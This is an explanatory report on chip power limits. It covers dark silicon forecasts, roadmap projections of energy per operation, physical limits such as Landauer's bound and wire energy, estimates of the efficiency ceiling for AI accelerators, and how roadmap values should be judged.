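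The forecast used two sets of transistor scaling factors, an optimistic set from the 2010 update of the ITRS and a conservative set from a 2010 talk by Borkar. The table gives the values at 8 nanometres relative to those at 45. The last two rows can be calculated from the others by assuming that the same area holds 32 times as many transistors.

| At 8 nm, relative to 45 nm | ITRS | Borkar |
|---|---|---|
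| Year of the 8 nm generation | 2024 | 2018 |
| Clock frequency | × 3.85 | × 1.34 |
| Supply voltage | × 0.62 | × 0.84 |
| Capacitance | × 0.08 | × 0.24 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.12 | × 0.22 |
| Power of a full chip | × 3.8 | × 7.0 |
| Share that a fixed budget can run | 26% | 14% |

Designers can do better than these shares by choosing more efficient cores, which is why the study needed a model of cores. The researchers collected data on 152 processors and fitted curves to the most efficient of the Intel and AMD designs at 45 nanometres. For a core with a score of q on SPEC CPU2006, a standard speed test, the curves are:

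Power = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301 watts

Area = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393 square millimetres

A core with a score of 35 needs about 23 watts and 27 square millimetres, and one with a score of 10 needs about 4 watts and 9 square millimetres. The first core is 3.5 times as fast as the second but uses 5.6 times the power. The researchers allowed 125 watts and 111 square millimetres for all cores together. These are the values for four Intel Nehalem cores without their larger caches.

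At 45 nanometres, a chip with either kind of core runs out of area before it runs out of power, so no silicon is dark. At 8 nanometres, with the ITRS scaling factors, 132 of the fast cores fit but the power budget is enough for only 45, which leaves 66 percent of the area dark. The chip can fit 385 of the smaller, slower cores and power 253 of them, which leaves 34 percent dark. The smaller cores therefore reduce dark silicon, provided that programs can use hundreds of them.

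Most programs cannot make full use of many cores. According to Amdahl's law, a program that can spread a fraction f of its work over N cores speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N). "Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" estimated values of f between 0.75 and 0.9999 for PARSEC, a set of 12 parallel programs. A program with f = 0.75 runs at most four times as fast as on one core, however many cores it has.

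The chip model also accounted for caches and memory bandwidth. It covered processors with a few strong cores and GPU-like chips with many weak ones, each in four arrangements, such as identical cores or one large core with many small ones. For every program and generation, the researchers tried 100 core designs. They added cores until they reached the area or power limit, and they required each doubling of the core count to raise performance by at least 10 percent.

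### The results

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated that 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. These figures exclude the large caches.

| Result at 8 nm, relative to a four-core chip at 45 nm | ITRS | Borkar |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up, best case | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Average speed-up, GPU-like chips | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| Largest speed-up of a single program | 46.6× | 10.9× |
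| Average gain per year | 16% | 14% |

The two sets of factors give similar yearly gains because Borkar expected the 8-nanometre generation six years earlier than the ITRS did. With both sets, dark area starts to dominate chips with strong cores at the 11-nanometre generation, which the study dates to 2021 with the ITRS factors and 2016 with Borkar's.

The paper's summary describes the shortfall as "a nearly 24-fold gap", and Esmaeilzadeh repeated the figure in an interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*). That figure is the difference between a 32-fold gain and a 7.9-fold gain, and their ratio is about 4. In the same interview, Esmaeilzadeh gave the 7.9-fold gain as 23 percent a year, which assumes it takes ten years. Over the period the ITRS factors cover, 2010 to 2024, it is 16 percent a year.

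Some of the area that the study counted as dark silicon was unused because the programs could not use more cores, not because of the power limit. When the researchers raised the power budget as far as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast as on the four-core chip. With power as the only limit and 99 percent of the work parallel, most programs reached a speed-up of about 15.

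The forecast of a half-dark chip depended heavily on the choice of general-purpose programs. For ray tracing, a graphics method in which the chip can compute every pixel separately, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon.

### Two other outlooks from 2011

*Scaling with Design Constraints* (Huang, Rajamani and colleagues, 2011) also compared ITRS scaling with more cautious industry expectations, but it scaled up one existing high-end processor instead of searching for the best core. Huang and colleagues noted that die sizes and core counts had both been growing in such processors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had assumed a fixed die area, which suits a desktop processor better than a server chip.

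Borkar and Chien considered a 100-square-millimetre desktop chip with a power budget of 65 watts. At 45 nanometres, it would use almost 90 watts if designers filled it with logic and less than 10 if they filled it with cache. A mix of 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache uses 65 watts, which matched Intel's Core 2 Duo. They expected the same budget in 2018 to allow 150 million logic transistors, only three times as many, and about 80 megabytes of cache.

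The industry wanted a 30-fold gain in performance over that decade. Borkar and Chien calculated that six large cores of the existing kind would give about 6 times the throughput, 30 smaller cores 13 times, and a mix of the two 11 times. To go further, they proposed replacing some of the cache with small cores that run close to the threshold voltage. These cores are slow but can do about ten times as much work per joule. Borkar and Chien therefore expected designers to fill the area with low-power circuits, while Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated how much area conventional cores would leave unused.

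### What chipmakers built

A processor's base clock is the speed it can sustain with all cores busy. The ratio of base clock to top clock is a rough measure of how far a fully loaded chip runs below its potential.

| Year | Processor | Cores | Base clock (GHz) | Top clock (GHz) | Base ÷ top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Intel Core i7-965 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.46 | 92% |
| 2016 | Intel Xeon E5-2699 v4 | 22 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 61% |
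| 2019 | AMD EPYC 7742 | 64 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 66% |
| 2022 | AMD EPYC 9654 | 96 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 2024 | AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 2.25 | 3.7 | 61% |

The power shortage is larger than these ratios suggest, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Running all 192 cores of the EPYC 9965 at 3.7 gigahertz would take about 820 watts if the voltage could stay the same, and about 2,200 watts if it had to rise in proportion to the clock. Within its actual limit of 500 watts, the chip could therefore run between 43 and 117 cores at top speed, leaving 39 to 78 percent of them dark. The forecast of more than half lies within this range, so it was about right on the shortage of power. AMD dealt with the shortage by slowing all the cores down.

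The forecast for the number of cores was much too low. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected the best chips with strong cores to have fewer than 64 cores even at 8 nanometres, and they warned that the multicore era might end as early as 2014. Torrellas's 2016 slides, *Toward Extreme-Scale Processor Chips*, list an Intel Xeon Phi with 72 cores that uses 260 watts, twice the study's power budget. The warning held up better for ordinary desktop computers. Intel's leading mainstream desktop processor of 2016 had four cores, as many as the i7-965 eight years earlier. Its 2024 successor, the Core i9-14900KS, combines eight large cores with 16 small ones, much like the mixture that Borkar and Chien had described.

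Designers also used a lot of chip area for cache. The i7-965 had 8 megabytes of shared cache, and the EPYC 9965 has 384. In phone and laptop chips, they added graphics processors, video circuits and other specialised units that are idle most of the time.

### Which assumptions failed

The assumption of a fixed power budget stopped holding first in servers. In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts "the physical limit for air cooling", but air-cooled H100 servers later removed more than five times as much heat from each chip. More power helped servers more than the dark silicon study's 500-watt test implied, because a server can run many independent jobs at once without needing one program to use every core.

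Silicon area was not fixed either, since AMD spread the cores of its server processors over a dozen dies. Much of the throughput gain came from the extra silicon and power. At base clock, the EPYC 9965 has 34 times the core-gigahertz of the i7-965, but only about 9 times as much per watt. Newer cores also do more work per cycle, so the true gain per watt is larger.

The ITRS factors were too optimistic about clock speed. Applied to an Intel Core 2 Duo, they predict an 8-nanometre core that uses 1.88 watts and runs at 11.78 gigahertz, almost twice the top clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues themselves considered such efficiency unlikely. In 2013 Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that some people in industry and academia found the conclusions too pessimistic. He also said his group's preliminary measurements suggested the projections had been too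 optimistic.

Transistor density also grew more slowly than the researchers assumed, so part of the predicted dark silicon never appeared. At the factor of 1.6 per generation that the 2013 ITRS gave for finished chips, five generations yield 10.5 times as many transistors instead of 32 times. With Borkar's factor for power per transistor, a fixed power budget could then run 43 percent of the chip at full speed instead of 14 percent.

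### Dark area as a design choice

Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits. Taylor uses the term more broadly, for area that runs below full speed or is idle some of the time. By his definition, a laptop's graphics processor is dark while the computer compiles a program, and so is a large cache when the program needs little data. Such area is useful even though the chip never runs all of it at once.

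Taylor argues that making chips smaller soon saves very little money, in response to the common objection that silicon is expensive and companies would shrink their chips before they paid for dark area. If a chip sells for 200 dollars and contains 10 dollars' worth of silicon, halving its area saves 5 dollars in the first generation, 2.50 in the next and 1.25 after that, while the costs of packaging and testing remain. A competitor who finds a use for the dark area can also sell a better chip. And if a chip halves in size at the same power, its power density doubles and it gets hotter. Taylor still expects some chips to shrink, mainly cheap ones with thin profit margins.

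Bin Sohail and colleagues object that leaving cores off wastes performance, and argue that designers should slow the clock until every core can run. The gain depends on how much time cores spend waiting for memory. If a core spends 80 percent of its time waiting for data, halving its clock speed doubles the computing time but not the waiting time, so the total time rises from 1 to 1.2. The core runs 17 percent slower but uses about half the power, so the same power budget can run two such cores, which together do 1.67 times the work. If the cores never waited for memory, two at half speed would do no more work than one at full speed.

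In simulations of the 11-nanometre generation, slowing all cores performed 81 percent better than dark silicon on memory-heavy programs and about the same on compute-heavy ones. For business software that must also respond quickly, a milder slowdown raised throughput by 29 percent and kept response times within 10 percent. The proposal relies on a simple model in which memory bandwidth grows with the number of cores, which is expensive to achieve. AMD's server processors take the same approach, but their clock speeds have levelled off at a little over 2 gigahertz instead of falling further with each generation.

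The other main use for dark area is specialised circuits. Taylor's group built small circuits that each run one frequently used piece of software and switch on only when needed. In their comparison, an ordinary processor core used 91 picojoules per instruction, and only 38 percent of that went to the circuits that carry out the operation. Most of the rest went to fetching and decoding instructions and to temporary storage. The specialised circuits avoid those steps and use 8 picojoules per instruction, about one-eleventh as much.

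The circuits save energy only on the software they cover. If they handle 80 percent of the instructions, the average energy per instruction falls from 91 to about 25 picojoules, a factor of 3.7, and further improvements to the same circuits add little. Bin Sohail and colleagues point out that specialisation would have to yield new savings in every generation to keep up with the power shortage, and that specialised chips are harder to design and program.

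## Energy per operation: projections and physical limits

Specialised circuits save energy because they need fewer switching events for each operation. Chipmakers can also reduce the energy used by each switching event. The 2022 projections from the IRDS More Moore group imply that this will only about double efficiency in 15 years. Physical limits allow much larger gains, but how much engineers can achieve depends mainly on wires and voltage.

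### How the roadmap projects efficiency

The IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) starts from the capacitance of a single transistor. The useful part of this capacitance lies between the gate and the channel beneath it. The rest, called fringing capacitance, lies between the gate and the neighbouring contacts. Fringing capacitance is now the larger part, and its share grows with each generation because shrinking brings the contacts closer to the gate.

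The group then puts the transistor into a model circuit, a chain of inverters in which each inverter drives a wire that branches to three others of the same size. One switching cycle charges and discharges the inverter's own output, the wire and the three inputs. At a supply voltage V, this turns the following energy into heat:

E = (C_driver + C_wire + C_load) × V²

The same capacitances determine the delay of one stage, together with the resistance of the driving transistor and of the wire:

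Delay = 0.69 × R_driver × C_driver + (0.69 × R_driver + 0.38 × R_wire) × C_wire + 0.69 × (R_driver + R_wire) × C_load

In processes finer than 10 nanometres, the largest delay term is usually R_wire × C_load. Thinner wires have more resistance, and a stronger driving transistor does not reduce this term. Slow wires also increase energy use indirectly, because they leave designers less spare speed to trade for a lower voltage.

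If an arithmetic operation takes n switching cycles, each using energy E, a chip performs 1 ÷ (n × E) operations per joule or, equivalently, operations per second per watt. If n stays constant, efficiency rises only as fast as E falls.

### The projected gains

The group's target is to cut the energy per switching event by more than 30 percent with each generation, at equal performance. In 2020 it forecast an average cut of 11 percent per generation, because voltage and capacitance had nearly stopped falling. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) derives similar figures from the 2022 edition. The yearly rates in the table, and the total gain for the 2020 edition, are calculated from the published figures. Each edition covers six generations, and therefore five steps.

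| | 2020 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2020–2034 | 2022–2037 |
| Fall in switching energy per generation | 11% | 13% |
| Efficiency gain over the whole period | 1.8× | 2.03× |
| Efficiency gain per year | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Throughput gain if cooling were no constraint | 14× | 14.6× |
| Throughput gain at constant power density | 3.8× | 2.03× |
| Final clock speed at constant power density | 0.8 GHz | 0.44 GHz |

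If manufacturers met the 30 percent target at every step, efficiency would rise sixfold between 2020 and 2034, or 13.6 percent a year.

The 2022 edition projects enough extra transistors and speed for 14.6 times the throughput per unit of area by 2037, but only 2.03 times the efficiency, so a chip of the same area would need 7.2 times the power. An accelerator like Nvidia's H100 would go from 700 watts to about 5,000. At constant power density, a core that could run at 3.18 gigahertz would have to slow to 0.44. The 2020 edition projects a throughput gain of 3.8 times under a power limit, but its figure for switching energy accounts for only 1.8 times. Its model chip must therefore either start below its thermal limit or do more work per switching event.

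The projected gains are not spread evenly over the years, though the yearly averages hide this. According to Frank and Edwards, the energy of a typical logic signal in the 2022 edition levels off at about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) around 2030. If the full 2.03-fold gain occurred by then, efficiency would grow by about 9 percent a year until 2030 and then stop growing.

The text of the 2020 edition makes similar projections. It expects gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel, to allow a lower supply voltage for a while, but not to start a lasting decline. The only way the group sees to reduce power after 2026 is to use transistors that switch more sharply than the thermal limit allows. Most candidates are too slow at normal voltages, so designers would have to use many of them in parallel.

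Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, reviewed the roadmap's speed and energy figures and concluded that progress may slow but will not stop soon. Frank and Edwards wrote that the end of efficiency gains in conventional CMOS "is nigh". Both views are consistent with gains of a few percent a year, far less than the industry is used to.

### What foundries and research programmes promise

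The companies that manufacture chips claim larger gains than the roadmap does.

| Process | Start of production | Compared with | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | N3E | 25–30% less power at the same speed |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | SF3 | 25% better power efficiency |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | Intel 3 | up to 15% more performance per watt |
| TSMC A16 | planned for late 2026 | N2P | 15–20% less power at the same speed |

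TSMC's generations are about three years apart, so a power saving of 25 to 30 percent is an efficiency gain of 10 to 13 percent a year. This is at least twice the roadmap's average, but close to the 9 percent a year that the 2022 edition would allow before 2030. N2 is also TSMC's first gate-all-around process, a change that the roadmap projected would lower the voltage. Lammers reported that N2 transistors perform especially well below 0.6 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 volts would by itself cut switching energy by 27 percent, about as much as TSMC claims for the whole process.

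The foundries' figures are also harder to achieve on a whole chip. A foundry chooses the test circuit and the operating point, and a customer can get the full power saving or the full extra speed, but not both. Memory cells and long wires improve less than logic, so a processor with large caches saves less than the foundry's figure.

Research programmes have set much higher goals. The US Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency Scaling over 2 Decades initiative aims for a 1,000-fold gain (Kaarsberg, 2024), which means doubling efficiency every two years, or improving it by 41 percent a year. In 2021, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium that funds university research, set a goal of a more than million-fold gain through new kinds of computing.

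At 4.8 percent a year, transistors and wires would contribute a factor of only 2.6 over two decades. The rest of the 1,000-fold gain would have to come from chip organisation, packaging and software. Frank and Edwards estimated how much such changes have contributed in the past by comparing the fastest supercomputers of 1997 and 2022, ASCI Red and Frontier. Operations per joule rose about 42,000-fold, and they attribute a factor of 200 to lower gate energy and 208 to architecture. This split is rough. They assumed a 3-nanometre process, but Frontier's processors were made on older ones, so architecture probably contributed more than a factor of 208.

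Architecture therefore improved efficiency by a factor of about 8.4 per decade. If architecture kept improving at that pace and the devices followed the roadmap, efficiency would rise about 180-fold in 20 years. The Department of Energy's goal is more than five times that increase.

### Heat from erasing a bit

Landauer's limit, the least restrictive lower limit on energy, applies to any device that erases information. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing it leaves only one possible state, which removes that entropy from the circuit. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

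Ordinary logic gates erase information whenever they compute. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. With random inputs, the gate receives 2 bits of information and passes on 0.81, so it must release at least 1.19 × kT ln 2, or 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. At the limit, a chip with a billion gates, each erasing one bit three billion times a second, would use 9 milliwatts, while a real processor with that many gates might use 100 watts. The roadmap's signal energy levels off at 0.2 femtojoules, about 70,000 times kT ln 2.

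### The energy of reliable switching

A gate running at Landauer's limit would be useless because thermal noise would constantly flip its bits. The chance that a random fluctuation crosses an energy barrier of height E between the two states is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2.

A chip with ten billion gates that switch a billion times a second has about 10²⁷ opportunities for an error in three years. Keeping the expected number of errors to one or fewer requires E = kT × ln(10²⁷), or 62 kT. This is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 90 times Landauer's limit.

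The roadmap's transistors come close to this level. Frank (2022) estimates in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, based on the 2022 edition, that gate energy will be about 80 kT per conducting path in a transistor by 2037. Switching one of the thin silicon sheets that form the channel will then move only about 14 electrons, or 3 at low voltage.

Frank and Edwards put the energy of a complete logic signal at 30 to 40 times that of one transistor gate, because the signal also has to charge wires, fringing capacitance and the inputs of several other gates. They estimate that the roadmap's remaining twofold gain and perhaps another fourfold gain would bring conventional transistors to the point where noise becomes a problem.

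### Wires

Moving data sets the tightest of the three lower limits on energy per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the roadmaps put wire capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every edition from 2007 to 2022. Capacitance per centimetre depends on the ratio between a wire's dimensions and its distance from its neighbours, which stays the same when everything shrinks together.

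The wire's capacitance is 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. Charging and discharging one micrometre of wire at 0.6 volts takes 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 femtojoules, about 25,000 times Landauer's limit. A one-millimetre wire takes 72 femtojoules.

Moving data over longer distances takes much more energy. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit multiplication or addition and about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching one 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as about 530 arithmetic operations.

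### The 2023 estimate of the ceiling

Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch wanted to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule to within about a factor of ten. They considered heat from switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They left out data storage, which uses little energy, and the brief current that flows while a gate switches, which would change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most.

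The estimate is for a chip at about room temperature that does 4-bit arithmetic, the lowest precision then expected for training neural networks. Low precision makes the estimate optimistic, because multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors.

The estimate for transistors is the energy of one switching event multiplied by the number of events per operation. The energy range comes from earlier studies of reliable switching. The derivation starts from 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for Landauer's limit, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the width of the range.

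Ho and colleagues estimated the number of events per operation from a 4-bit multiplier. It consists of 16 AND gates (96 transistors), 8 full adders (224) and 4 half adders (48), for a total of 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300, since designers can merge some of the parts. If 10 percent of the transistors switch in each cycle, an operation takes 30 events.

The upper end of the range is 3,000 events because a real processor also needs control circuits. This overhead was checked against the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can complete in a clock cycle. If a third of those transistors are used for 16-bit operations, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

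For the wires, they used:

Energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²

One estimate assumes that a transistor charges at least one wire each time it switches. It calculates the wire's length from how much wire the H100's 700 watts could charge, which is about 240 nanometres per switching transistor. This is five times the spacing between neighbouring gates, and the estimate assumes that the ratio will hold as transistors shrink.

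| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor event | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier studies of reliable switching |
| Events and wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | tenfold improvement; present value |
| Wire length per event | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 5 × smallest possible transistor; 5 × gate spacing in 2037 |
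| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | low-voltage experiments; 2022 IRDS |

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. For wires alone, the paper reports a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but its inputs give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The reported range matches a calculation that uses V instead of V². This error does not seem to affect the final estimate. Using V, the typical value for wires alone would be 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and adding transistors could only lower it, but the published figure for wires and transistors together is higher.

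Leakage turned out to be negligible. In a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, planar transistors that leak 10 nanoamperes each would waste 520 watts, while the best fin-shaped transistors would waste about 0.01 watts.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lowest voltages in the table. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, a swing of 0.1 volts changes the current by a factor of at most 46. A transistor that leaks one picoampere per micrometre of width, the lowest leakage in the paper, could then deliver only 46 picoamperes per micrometre when it is on. At a width of 50 nanometres, it would need about 4 microseconds to charge 0.1 femtofarads, so the chip would run at well below a megahertz. Ho and colleagues neglect leakage on the condition that voltages stay high enough, and they say others could improve the model for lower voltages.

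The estimate combines the ranges by drawing random values for each quantity many thousands of times, treating each order of magnitude as equally likely and allowing for unknown correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5). Roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

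Ho and colleagues then compared this ceiling with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. Assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided the ceiling by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴, about 207 times the H100's figure. They read the result as a 50 percent chance that efficiency gains will end after another factor of 207. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times.

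### The room above the chips of 2026

Nvidia specifies 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training on Rubin, its accelerator generation for 2026. Press reports put Rubin's power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which implies 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, 240 to 310 times below the ceiling. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second for running trained models, a rate that depends on compressing the data. At that rate, Rubin would be 170 to 220 times below the ceiling.

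These factors are no smaller than the 207 of 2023 because of how Ho and colleagues converted between precisions. Under their square law, halving the number of bits should quadruple the operations per joule. In actual accelerators the gain is usually about twofold, because the energy used to move data and control the chip falls more slowly than the energy used by the multipliers. A fairer comparison with the H100 uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout. Nvidia's Blackwell of 2024 does about 2.1 × 10¹² such operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 140.

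Most of the remaining room for improvement depends on better wires and lower voltages. If an operation charges 300 wires, the middle of the range, but each wire keeps its present capacitance, stays 210 nanometres long and runs at 0.6 volts, the ceiling drops to about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule. That is only 11 to 15 times Rubin's efficiency.

A wire length of 210 nanometres is a realistic assumption for the next decade. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research centre, keeps the gate spacing at 42 nanometres from the A10 generation (nominally 1 nanometre) to A5 (0.5 nanometres). Five gate spacings are then 210 nanometres, slightly longer than the longest wire Ho and colleagues considered. Stacking transistors in layers could still shorten the wires, and both imec and the IRDS expect further density gains to come from stacking.

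Lowering the voltage is the other large source of savings. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes power and energy efficiency as the ultimate limit on adding transistors, and calls for new kinds of transistor that perform well at less than 0.3 volts. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 volts would cut switching energy to a quarter.

If the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ceiling has about a one in six chance of being at least 1,000 times above the H100. Conventional arithmetic circuits alone are therefore unlikely to reach the Department of Energy's goal, although that goal also counts gains in software. A million-fold gain is far outside the estimated range, which is consistent with the Semiconductor Research Corporation's call for new kinds of computing.

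### Missing ranges, and which limits are tight

Ho and colleagues criticise the IRDS and similar forecasts for not clearly explaining their methods or giving uncertainty ranges. Their example is a 2005 paper in which Frank predicted that the technology of the time would reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. Without an uncertainty range, it is unclear whether later graphics processors contradict this prediction.

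The complaint about methods is only partly fair, since the 2020 edition of the IRDS includes its model circuit and delay formula. The complaint about ranges is justified. A forecast of 11 percent less energy per generation gives a gain of 1.8 times by 2034, while 5 percent would give 1.3 and 20 percent would give 3.1. Readers cannot tell which of these the group considered plausible. Gargini (2025) expects researchers to use the roadmap for planning 10 to 15 years ahead and product developers for 1 to 5, so researchers most need a range because they rely on the roadmap's least certain years.

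A range is also only as reliable as the limits used to set it. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) sorts limits by origin (fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems) and calls each one tight or loose depending on how close it is to practice. Landauer's limit is fundamental but very loose. Limits from wires and supply voltage are much tighter, but they depend on materials and designs that engineers can change.

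Markov's main example of a limit that failed comes from chip printing. In optical theory, a lens cannot focus light to a spot smaller than the wavelength divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture. With 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.4, the smallest spot is 69 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used this light down to the 14-nanometre generation, by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Markov concludes that a tight limit has to allow for future optimisation. Ho and colleagues do this with wide ranges, while the IRDS mostly projects known technology forwards.

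Published limits also differ partly because they count different things. Frank and Edwards put the energy of a transistor's gate at 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in 2022 and estimate that it could fall by a factor of at most about 8, to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That floor is within the range that Ho and colleagues give for one event. Ho and colleagues find much more room for improvement because they also allow for fewer events per operation and shorter wires.

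### Ways past the ceiling

The ceiling on operations per joule applies to digital chips that work near room temperature, store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and dissipate the energy of each signal. Changing any of these conditions could raise it, but each change has drawbacks.

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a chip from 300 kelvin to 4 kelvin lowers the limit by a factor of 75. But an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need several times more work. Cooling also makes transistors switch more sharply, which can reduce total energy use in chips operating far above Landauer's limit, but only if it saves more energy than the refrigerator uses.

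Analogue circuits represent a number as a continuous voltage or current, so one wire can carry a number that would need several wires in a digital chip. Markov doubts that they can replace digital computers in general, because errors accumulate in long calculations and large analogue systems are hard to build. Computing inside the memory and sending data as light are both meant to reduce the energy used to move data. Ho and colleagues left both out of their estimate because it covers only chips that keep memory separate from logic and represent data as electric charge.

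Frank proposes recovering the energy of each signal through adiabatic switching. When a gate suddenly connects a capacitance C to the supply, half of the energy CV² turns into heat in the transistor, however good the transistor is. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is smaller and the loss is about (RC ÷ t) × CV², where R is the resistance of the path. With an RC of 1 picosecond and a ramp of 50 picoseconds, the loss is 0.02 CV² instead of 0.5 CV². The circuit returns the rest to the power supply, which has to store and reuse it.

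To get the full benefit, the logic must also be reversible, so that the circuit never erases a bit it could have kept. Markov was sceptical that this would save much energy in practice, because conventional chips use 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. Even if reversible logic eliminated the energy used by all the other circuits, the chip's total energy use would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3. Adiabatic switching avoids much of this objection because it charges the wires gradually too. Frank's group at Sandia included 10 femtofarads of wiring capacitance at every connection in its simulations and still found very small losses.

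The larger difficulty is speed. A slower ramp saves switching energy but allows more leakage, so total energy use is lowest at an intermediate speed. Frank and Edwards estimated how much more throughput adiabatic circuits could deliver than conventional circuits from the same power and area. With 2022-generation transistors at their standard voltage, the advantage peaked at 21 times at a power density of 0.18 watts per square centimetre. With optimised voltages and 2028-generation transistors, it reached 104 times at very low power.

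These power densities are far below those of AI accelerators. Speed grows with the square root of power in adiabatic circuits but in direct proportion to power in conventional ones, so the adiabatic advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of power density. The H100 dissipates 86 watts per square centimetre, about 480 times the density at which the 21-fold gain occurs. The square root of 480 is 22, so in a single layer the advantage would be gone. To keep it, a designer would have to spread the H100's power over hundreds of stacked layers. The approach would also need power supplies that recycle nearly all their energy at high frequency, new design software, and algorithms in which the extra steps of reversible logic do not cancel the savings.

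## How accurate the roadmaps were, and how to judge it

The 2001 edition of the ITRS projected that in 2016 processors would have clocks of 28.8 gigahertz and wiring with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 22 nanometres. The clock projection was about seven times too high, while Intel's finest wiring that year had a half-pitch of 26 nanometres. Whether the clock figure counts as a failed prediction depends partly on what it was meant to represent. The roadmap describes the numbers in its tables in three ways, and each needs a different test.

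### What a roadmap value claims

Some of the roadmap's own wording presents it as a forecast. The ITRS committee wrote in 2001 that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" over 15 years, and that its tables gave the best current estimates of when each technology would enter production. A forecast is wrong if the industry falls well short of it or reaches it much sooner than predicted.

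In the same introduction, the committee wrote that it had compiled the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry had to develop to keep up with Moore's law and its other trends. On this reading, the values are requirements. The 28.8 gigahertz figure then means only that processors would run that fast in 2016 if clock speeds kept pace with the transistor speeds the trend required. Slower processors in 2016 do not refute that statement, but an error in the calculation would.

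The committee also used the tables to coordinate companies. Makers of printing machines and makers of light-sensitive coatings, for example, need each other's products to be ready in the same year, and a shared date lets both invest. The committee set the summary values partly as a "top-down business incentive", to offset the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own fields, so some of the optimism was deliberate. A value can also come true because everyone planned for it, which shows good coordination more than foresight.

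In his 2002 slides, Kahng listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the roadmap's tensions, alongside competition between companies. He did not say whether requirement or prediction should take priority.

The cells were coloured to prevent confusion, and the 2001 committee warned that it would be a serious mistake to ignore the colours and treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation". It divided the red values, which had no known solution, into two kinds. The industry would eventually reach the first kind, perhaps late, even though it had little confidence in any proposed solution. It would never reach the second kind, because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or progress would end. Both kinds were red in the tables, so readers could not tell which values the working groups expected the industry never to reach.

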